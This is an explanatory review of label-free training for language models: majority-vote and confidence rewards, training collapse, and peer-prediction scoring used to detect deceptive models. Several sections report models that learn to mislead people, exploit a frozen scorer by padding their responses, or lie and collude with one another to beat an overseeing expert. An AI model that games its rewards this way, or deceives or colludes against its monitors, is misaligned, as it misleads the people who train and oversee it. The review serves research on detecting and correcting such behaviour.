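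Without an answer key, a developer would still notice some failures, such as every label being "True", many labels contradicting each other, or the model denying that Paris is in France. Labels that follow party leaning would pass these checks. They are varied and mostly consistent, and the model can predict them from each other, so ICM would give them a high score. A second method might well agree with the first, as most methods did on LIAR. Fine-tuning on these labels would then produce a model that confidently answers new questions along party lines.

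Testing the method on a benchmark first is only partly reassuring. A benchmark needs known answers, so it tends to contain questions that people can easily settle, and the truth is more likely to be the most prominent feature on those questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No labelled cases would exist to test the method on, and its failure might go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

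A developer could still look for warning signs. On LIAR, a developer who ran both the prompt about leaning and the prompt about correctness would probably have noticed that the two sets of labels were suspiciously similar, even without knowing whether any claim was true. But the developer would first have to suspect that leaning was the problem.

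## Training runs that reward a model for agreeing with itself

ICM finishes labelling before any training on its labels begins. In reinforcement learning, the model can instead label each question during training, so every update affects the labels that come after it. The simplest version builds on a familiar trick. People who use a language model on a hard problem often sample several answers and keep the most common one, which tends to be right more often than a single answer. *Majority-vote reward* trains the model on the outcome of this vote:

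1. Sample a group of answers to a question, for example 32.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give each sampled answer a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely, then move on to other questions.

### Fifteen votes on one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 15 samples is right about 79% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time. With 101 samples, these figures become 98% and 2%. Adding samples therefore makes the majority more accurate on questions the model usually gets right, and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong.

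Each vote also influences the next. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5. If the right answer wins the first vote, its probability rises from 60% to 69%, and its chance of winning the next vote rises from 79% to 94%. If training continues until the model always gives the same answer, that answer is right about 89% of the time for questions that started at 60%, and about 11% of the time for those that started at 40%.

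*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proved a more general result. If the same answer wins every vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to one, whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had stated a similar result. The 2026 paper extended the analysis to rewards for confidence, which also *sharpen* a model, meaning they strengthen the preferences it started with.

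Sharpening can raise a model's score without teaching it anything. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. If training makes it always give the answer that was more likely at the start, its accuracy rises to 70%. A majority vote over many of the original model's answers would have achieved the same accuracy without training. If the model instead started at 60% on 30 questions and 40% on 70, the same training would lower its accuracy from 46% to 30%.

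### One answer for every question

In the 15-vote example, a model that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.63. A model that always gives the same answer to a question earns 1, and it can do this by giving the same answer to *every* question, which is the uninformative equilibrium again. The multi-question payment rules would give such a model zero because they subtract matches between different questions, which majority-vote reward doesn't do.

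Some training runs end this way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few stray words and the answer "1".

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that learned to answer "0" to every science question. On one question, the model correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave "0" as its final answer. In peer prediction terms, it had stopped reporting a signal it still had.

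A model could earn just as much reward by becoming certain of a different answer to each question as by becoming certain of the same answer to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for why training leads to the constant answer. A change that affects all questions, such as making "1" more likely everywhere, increases reward on all of them at once, while a change that affects one question increases reward only on that question. The pull towards a shared answer therefore tends to grow with the number of questions. In one experiment, removing the shared direction from the model's output prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But in a full network, correcting the imbalance between answers was not enough, because the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

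### Large gains before the collapse

These runs can produce impressive gains before they collapse. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model by majority vote on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tests it on the same questions. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, before and after training.

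| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

When Zuo and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with itself on the MATH-500 test questions, it did nearly as well on them as when they trained it on the correct answers. The gains carried over to benchmarks it had not trained on. On another set of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Learning to give its original majority answer more consistently on each question can't explain that gain, so something the model learned on some questions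 must have helped on others.

The model probably learned, in part, to finish its answers. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 26% on the easiest problems and 36% on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its score. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71% and cut its average response from about 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 600, with a limit of 3,072. On the hardest problems, where knowledge presumably matters more, accuracy rose only from 22% to 39%.

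Zuo and colleagues also argue that wrong majority answers do less harm than one might expect, because every other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero. They call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were.

Rewarding a model for matching its most common answer can move it away from the truth even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose 11 of 64 samples agree on a wrong answer, 3 are correct, and the other 50 are scattered among different wrong answers. The reward is right for those 50, or 78% of the samples. But training makes the wrong answer shared by the 11 more likely, and it discourages the 3 correct answers as strongly as the 50 scattered ones.

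Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on others. Its accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the training sets, majority-vote reward did about as well as training on correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

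### Rewarding confidence

Training can also reward a model for being confident in what it writes, without comparing answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*. Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform across the vocabulary, averaged over the response.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 maths problems separately with each of three rewards, then tested each version on maths (GSM8K and MATH-500) and code (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval).

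| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on maths but better on code, which none of the three runs had trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole response rather than just the final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its improvement came from learning to reply coherently.

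Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated this kind of improvement from better reasoning. They tested self-certainty and two rewards based on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below its starting level. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model initially got 291 answers right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, it got 289 right, and only one was in the wrong format. With a grader that required the right format, its score would have risen from 260 to 288, although it solved two fewer problems.

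After 40 steps, it got only 261 right. (Zhang and colleagues give 235, but the other entries in their table imply that this is the number of wrong answers.)

They attribute both the rise and the fall to a decline in words such as "but" and "wait", which a model uses to change course. In one model, these words became more than a third less frequent over 80 steps. At first this helped the model reach an answer before running out of space, but later it made the model commit to its first idea too soon. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little from these rewards, while a model with extensive maths training kept improving.

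### What predicts collapse

He and colleagues compared majority vote, self-certainty and three other confidence rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
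- Majority vote and self-certainty lasted longest, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, runs with 32 or 128 training questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues had suggested a reason. Once all the samples for a question agree, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the question stops changing the model. This soon happens to every question in a small set, but in a large set there are always new questions on which the model can gain reward by giving more uniform answers.

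He and colleagues also trained the model on one question at a time. Training only strengthened the model's existing preference on 22 of 25 questions, and changed whether its top answer was correct on the other 3. Training on single questions where the most rewarded response was mostly wrong still taught the model to answer two other questions correctly.

The same happened with 32 questions chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet accuracy on two separate maths benchmarks had improved. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores might have concluded that the votes were accurate.

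*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers one way to understand this. Across a batch of questions, reward errors that push the model in unrelated directions partly cancel out, but errors that push it in the same direction add up. Errors that pull the model towards a constant answer all push in the same direction, so they add up.

Two studies try to predict the outcome. In one, He and colleagues propose the "model collapse step", the point in a majority-vote run at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those based on the correct answers. Across seven models, it ranged from step 14 to step 195, and the models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The definition requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say the measure does not. A developer without correct answers would need another sign of collapse, such as identical answers to different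 questions.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats each question as a race between its leading answers, and gives a formula that predicts before training which races are still undecided. Knowing which answer will win could help a developer decide which questions to check, but it doesn't show whether that answer is true.

### Random rewards as a control

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random to test whether a model can improve without any useful signal. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate that followed, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025 problems.

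The review describes three explanations.

The first concerns *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Even when the rewards are random, clipping can favour what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model already tended to reason in a style like computer code, which helps with maths.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training makes Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

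The third explanation focuses on the strength of the starting model. Its supporters calculate that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains from random rewards, and they report such gains on some models outside the Qwen family.

The prompt may matter too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format, so an unsuitable prompt can produce a low starting score that is easy to improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards and meaningless strings of tokens in place of questions. The results differed greatly depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. According to the paper, the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

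These findings make the Qwen results hard to interpret. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 36.7 points, but random rewards produced more than half that gain on the same model and benchmark in a different set-up. The 15-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence that the votes contain real information, since random rewards did little for Llama models. Zhao and colleagues also compared Intuitor with random rewards and found that random rewards led to collapse, while self-certainty gave stable gains.

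### Errors that a model keeps repeating

Voting works best when a model's errors vary from sample to sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counted repeated and varying errors separately in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about the same number of repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

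*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that many such errors also persist when the set-up changes. Several experimenters ran GPQA questions on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In 28% of the distinct cases, every experimenter who ran the question got a confident wrong answer, and in 50% at least one did. Some of these errors depended on the order of the options, since a smaller version of the model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or seemed to have the wrong answer in the key.

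Tuning a model to be a helpful assistant may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at errors that tuned models made with at least 95% confidence. For 68.4% of these, the model invented the same false name when asked again. The paper also found that disagreement among sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 for pretrained models, but 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, which is almost no better than guessing.

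Majority-vote reward cannot correct an error that appears in every sample, because all the samples get the same reward and the question produces no update. Training strengthens errors that appear in most samples but not all. Voting can correct fewer errors in larger models, because scale mainly removes the errors that voting could have corrected.

### Copying the answer to a neutral prompt

Another kind of consistency training compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, for example by disguising a harmful request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats both as cases where irrelevant text changes the model's behaviour.

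The method records the model's answer to a neutral prompt, then trains the model to respond the same way when the prompt also contains a user's opinion or a jailbreak. One version compares the written responses, and another compares the model's activations. Comparing responses gave better protection against jailbreaks, while comparing activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

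Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but switches to Sydney when the user says "I think it's Sydney". Consistency training teaches it to keep saying Canberra. But if the model answers Sydney when the user suggests nothing, the same training teaches it to keep saying Sydney, even to a user who suggests Canberra. If the model is right on 80% of questions asked without a suggestion and the training works perfectly, it will be right 80% of the time whatever the user suggests. Users who suggest wrong answers get better answers than before, but correct suggestions no longer help.

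This narrower aim makes the method safer than majority-vote reward. Giving the same answer to every question would fail, because the recorded answers differ from question to question. Developers also know in advance which influence they want to remove, whereas a reward for agreement doesn't specify how the model should reach agreement. The method still depends on something else to make the neutral answers correct.

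### Stopping early, freezing the labels and checking a few answers

The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on that subset peaked. Accuracy on the other benchmarks peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to keep most of the gains. Stopping early doesn't correct wrong votes, and it requires labelled questions similar enough to the others that accuracy on both peaks at about the same time.

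Shafayat and colleagues also tried *frozen labels*. They computed the original model's majority-vote answer to each question once, then trained against those answers. This removes the reward for answering "1" to everything, because the labels no longer change as the model changes. Training was much more stable than with updated labels and accuracy was comparable, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.

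Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they used a frozen copy of the original model to score self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to its responses, and its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer avoided the problem. The results probably differ because frozen labels reward only one answer to each question, whereas with a frozen scorer the model can use any text that raises its score.

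A *curriculum* restricts or orders the training questions by difficulty. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, measuring ease by either the model's true accuracy or the size of its majority. Neither version collapsed during three passes through the data, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with correct answers on the full set. Selecting by majority size needs no correct answers, but it keeps the model's most confident errors and drops the hard questions. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

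Other methods change the reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied a bonus for rare answers in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when added before the division, but not when added afterwards. This is probably because the division magnifies reward differences more as the samples converge. It turns a difference of 1 into 2 when half the samples match the majority, and into about 7 when 98% do. A bonus added afterwards stays the same size, so the majority reward outweighs it just when rare answers are closest to disappearing. Preserving rare answers prevents premature certainty, but they aren't necessarily better answers.

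The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes further safeguards. One rewards agreement across related questions and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. Another intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the vote. The survey concludes that such methods make training less likely to reinforce errors but still depend on the model's own distribution of answers.

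Outside checks can break that dependence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they influence the vote, so a popular false answer can lose. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own work on puzzles that involve finding an arithmetic expression with a given value, where checking is much easier than solving. The models began to exploit the checker at around step 200, but the rewards later became more accurate again and the models kept improving. This approach suits puzzles, code and formal proofs better than questions where checking is as hard as answering.

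A developer can also combine votes with some correct answers. *TraPO* (2025) does this by using a small labelled set to guide training on a large unlabelled one. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which answers are most worth checking. Using the correct answers to choose which questions to check greatly reduced collapse. A developer couldn't do this in practice, but the result shows how much a good choice could help.

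*GeoMin* (2026) learns from labelled questions how correct and incorrect responses differ, then uses those differences to decide which of the model's own rewards to trust on unlabelled questions. With correct answers for only 10% of the questions, it outperformed models trained with all the answers. The method relies on correct and incorrect responses differing in similar ways across the labelled and unlabelled questions. If people can check only the easy questions, the differences that GeoMin learns from them may not carry over to the hard ones.

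## Experiments that score language models against one another

Majority-vote reward cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in every sample, but another model might not make that mistake. Several researchers have therefore scored language models against each other, using payment rules from peer prediction as training rewards or as measures of quality.

### Paying for a better prediction

In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) give three agents different roles. The *source* and the *target* each answer a question. The *expert* predicts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's answer, and the source earns more if its answer improves the prediction.

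Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, put language models in all three roles. If *A*ₛ is the source's answer and *A*ₜ is the target's, the source earns

log P(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log P(*A*ₜ),

where P is the probability that the expert assigns. The models being scored, called *participants*, take turns as source and target. Each participant's score is the total it earns as a source, over all targets and experts.

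Suppose two participants are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and half of all facts are "yes". The expert initially assigns 50% to each of the target's two possible answers. After seeing the source's answer, it assigns 68% to the target giving the same answer. The source scores log₂(0.68/0.50) = 0.44 bits if the answers match and log₂(0.32/0.50) = −0.64 bits if they differ. The average is 0.096 bits, which is the mutual information between the two participants' answers. If 90% of facts are "yes" instead, a source that has seen "no" has an expected score of 0.05 bits for reporting "no" and −0.05 bits for saying "yes", so reporting truthfully scores better even when the observation is surprising.

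In slides about the method, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle: how many turns does a circle of radius 1 make when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows it is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but people who think it is 3 will not guess that anyone says 4. A well-informed answer should therefore help the expert more than a badly informed one.

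This can't be right for an expert whose probabilities are consistent, because the payment equals the logarithm of P(*A*ₛ, *A*ₜ) / (P(*A*ₛ) P(*A*ₜ)), which stays the same when source and target swap. A participant who is always right and one who is right 80% of the time each earn 0.28 bits from the other. The better one earns more only when there is someone else to predict. With a third participant who is right 80% of the time, the perfect one earns 0.56 bits in total and the others earn 0.37 each.

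In the experiments, the expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, and shows how both answered three earlier questions. It then gives a new question and Alice's answer, and the researchers compute the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. They repeat this without Alice's answers and take the difference. The answers are full explanations, typically several hundred words long, so the reasoning affects the difference much more than the conclusion does. A shared writing style could also affect it.

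### An early test on written reviews

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used a language model as the expert and human reviewers as the source and target. The reviews covered 1,000 restaurants and 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. To avoid rewarding a shared style, they first had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite every review in a standard form. They then replaced reviews with worse ones and checked whether the scores fell.

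Scores fell when the researchers substituted a review of a different restaurant or paper and when they deleted every second sentence. For the papers, human reviews scored higher than reviews by GPT-4, which scored higher than reviews by GPT-3.5. Conditioning on the paper's abstract increased the penalty for AI-written reviews.

The score evidently detects missing information. The ranking of people above models is harder to interpret, because the target was always a human reviewer, and people may simply notice the same things as each other. Both models are also long out of date, and the same test might now penalise an AI-written review for a good point that human reviewers tend to miss.

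### Swapped answers in plain language

The determinant mechanism treats answers as arbitrary symbols, so it cannot distinguish honesty from a consistent swap of "yes" and "no". A language model could use the meaning of "yes" to tell them apart, but whether this works depends on how far the expert adapts to the participants. The table shows the source's average payment in bits for the 80% participants at even odds, both with an expert that has learned how the participants answer and with one that assumes they are honest.

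| What the participants do | Expert that has learned their habits | Expert that assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Only the source swaps its answers | 0.096 | −0.296 |
| Both swap their answers | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0 | 0.444 |

The trusting expert penalizes a source that swaps its answers on its own, but not two sources that swap theirs together. It also brings back the uninformative equilibrium, because it keeps treating every "yes" as informative. The adaptive expert gives no reward for constant answers, but it can decode swapped ones.

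If 90% of facts are "yes", the trusting expert gives a score of 0.25 bits when both participants swap "yes" and "no" in their answers, and 0.02 bits when both are honest. Matching on an answer the expert considered unlikely scores higher than matching on a likely one, and most matches after the swap are on unlikely answers.

A real expert falls somewhere between the two, since it has general knowledge of language and has seen three earlier answers from each participant. Long explanations probably help. Two participants can swap "yes" and "no" without planning, but an open question has many wrong answers, and if two liars choose different ones, their answers will not help the expert predict either.

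### What the theorems assume

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove two theorems. The first assumes a *shared prior*, meaning all participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher reward, though some give the same reward.

The theorem is stated for experts as well, but the proof of this last part covers only participants. The method rewards an expert for the accuracy of both its predictions, so an expert would prefer participants who are easy to predict. In the even-odds example, the expert averages −1.90 bits when the participants are honest and 0 when they always say "yes". Schoenebeck and Yu avoided this problem by subtracting three times the expert's first score from the source's reward, which makes honesty best for the three agents as a group. Qiu,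 Carroll and Allen subtract it only once, to get a more stable measure of quality. This does not affect their experiments, where the experts are not trained, but it could matter if a developer trained all the roles together.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each participant and expert may have different beliefs, as long as all of them come from the same population and do not differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a lone liar can gain at most a small amount *ε*. The theorem requires at least

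(16*C*/*ε*) × ln(*C*/*ε* + |𝒜|/*δ*)

of each. Here *C* measures how strongly answers can be related and how much beliefs can differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and *δ* is the permitted probability of failure. If *C* is 5, *ε* is 0.5 and *δ* is 5%, a question with four options needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the number is about 800,000. (One step of the proof has *ε*² in place of *ε*, which would roughly double both figures.) The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one is too far from the experiments to explain their results.

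Both theorems cover only one agent departing from honesty at a time. The slides also mention that Alice earns nothing by revealing information that tells the expert nothing about anyone else's answer. This gap could matter a great deal for a model with more knowledge than its peers. The slides suggest using a large and diverse group to address both this and collusion, but call such fixes "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

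### Restoring a model trained to deceive

For their training experiment, Qiu, Carroll and Allen made Llama 3.1 8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then tried to restore it without correct answers. Four copies of the original model answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. One had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size of the participants.

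The researchers paired high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than training on scores from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

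This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so a method that favoured the typical answer would also have picked out many of the lies. The researchers also computed the scores before training began, so the model could not produce new answers during training and learn which ones the expert overrated, which is how many reward signals fail. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored honesty without adding knowledge.

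In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated three small models. The models answered each maths problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Each earlier model was then trained on its own answer, with more weight if that answer did little to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, but it is unclear why. Feng, Zhang and colleagues say that larger updates correct the answers that fit the reference badly, but their formula makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer fits worst. The gains may instead come from the last model in each round, which trains on the reference answer itself.

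### Do higher scores mean better answers?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen also used the scores to compare models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, larger Llama models tended to score higher, from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion to 405 billion. Across subjects, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A narrow category such as general knowledge may rest on few data points, but a developer who used the score there could easily have chosen the worse model.

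Another test measured how well scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. The participating models had 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table compares peer prediction with direct judging and with a method based on consistency.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
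| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best with small experts, while direct judging worked best with large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but that can't fully explain them. If half the answers were correct and a bell-shaped score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would be about 0.8. The comparison also doesn't explain why the sign changes.

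A likelier reason is that unexpected matches score higher. If the expert can already answer a question correctly, it predicts that the target will too, so a source that gives the right answer improves that prediction only a little. When the source makes a common mistake, the expert assigns that mistake a higher probability, which improves its prediction a lot if the target makes the same mistake. In the 90% example, a match on the expected answer scores 0.08 bits and a match on the unexpected answer scores 0.56. This might also explain the result for general knowledge, where the expert could probably answer many of the questions.

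### Catching liars with a weak expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen report that peer prediction can detect deception better when the expert is weaker. They gave copies of one model either honest or deceptive instructions, and measured how well the scores predicted which instructions each copy had received. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

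They compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer with little help from a witness. A weak juror must rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a weak juror more and a lying one does more harm. The pattern also held when the liar was the question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained with simulated human approval. That model had learned to mislead people without being told to.

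Results for pairs are less consistent and clearly depend on more than the size gap between the expert and the participants. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model faced each other, the 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 66% to 80% of questions for five larger models, and on 54% for copies of itself. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on 81% of questions with participants about a fifth of its size, and a 3-billion-parameter one on only 44% with participants more than twice its size.

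With only two participants, an expert with consistent probabilities would give both nearly the same score. These successes therefore depend on how real language models differ from the theory. They may be reliable in practice, but the theorems give no reason to expect them to continue with other models or under training. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which brings back a little ground truth.

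### When liars are not outnumbered

Qiu, Carroll and Allen varied how many of four Llama participants they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three of the four were lying, the liars scored higher.

The 360-million-parameter expert did better: its scores still favoured honesty when half the participants were lying, and were mixed when three of them were. The researchers also tested the comparison that the theorems concern, which is whether a participant would score higher by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same. With the small expert, switching generally lowered the score however many of the others were lying. This comparison can favour honesty even when a lying majority outscores the honest minority.

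These tests involve only a mild form of collusion. The lying models had the same instructions but did not agree on which false answers to give. Models that gave the same false answers would be easier to predict from each other. Training could produce this pattern without any agreement, since each model would receive more reward as its answers came to match the others'.

### Judges that pay one another

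*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant mechanism to models that check answers. One model answers multiple-choice questions, and three judge models, each with about 7 billion parameters, label every answer correct or incorrect. The judges label answers to eight questions at a time, and each judge's total score is the sum of its determinant scores with the other two. Over ten rounds, the method adjusts each judge's probability of labeling an answer correct in the direction that raises its total score, without changing the models' weights.

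The table gives accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad set of exam questions (MMLU) and GPQA.

| Benchmark | Best rival method | Weakest judge before | Strongest judge before | Majority of judges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 70.5% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 57.2% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

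The rival methods also take a majority vote of the three judges, so two weak judges can outvote a strong one. The gains over the strongest judge alone are smaller, at 1 point on ARC-Easy, 4 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MMLU. On GPQA, where each question has four options, every method did worse than random guessing.

Most of the improvement came from the weaker judges catching up. On ARC-Challenge, the two that started below 60% finished at about 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. (The text of the paper calls this Qwen judge the weakest at the start, but its own table shows that it was the strongest on every benchmark except GPQA.)

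The incentive theorem does not explain these gains. It shows that a judge should report its own judgement, but a judge that goes from 57% to 86% has evidently stopped reporting its original one. The theorem also assumes that a judge uses the same strategy on every question, whereas the method adjusts each answer separately, so the judges can move towards each other on individual questions. The game looks more like a way of pooling the judges' confidence than of making them report truthfully. Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges converge to a truthful equilibrium, but the proof assumes that they start near a truthful strategy and stay there.

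Pooling cannot fix a mistake that all the judges make. In one example from the paper, the answering model was given a question about learned behaviour and answered with a mouse running from a coyote. All three judges accepted this at first. After the game, one judge rejected it, but the other two still accepted it.

### Mistakes that models share

Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' labels are independent given the correct answer, because each model runs separately. But models that can't communicate may still have learned the same mistakes. One of the three judges also wrote the answers, and another was built on a model from the same family.

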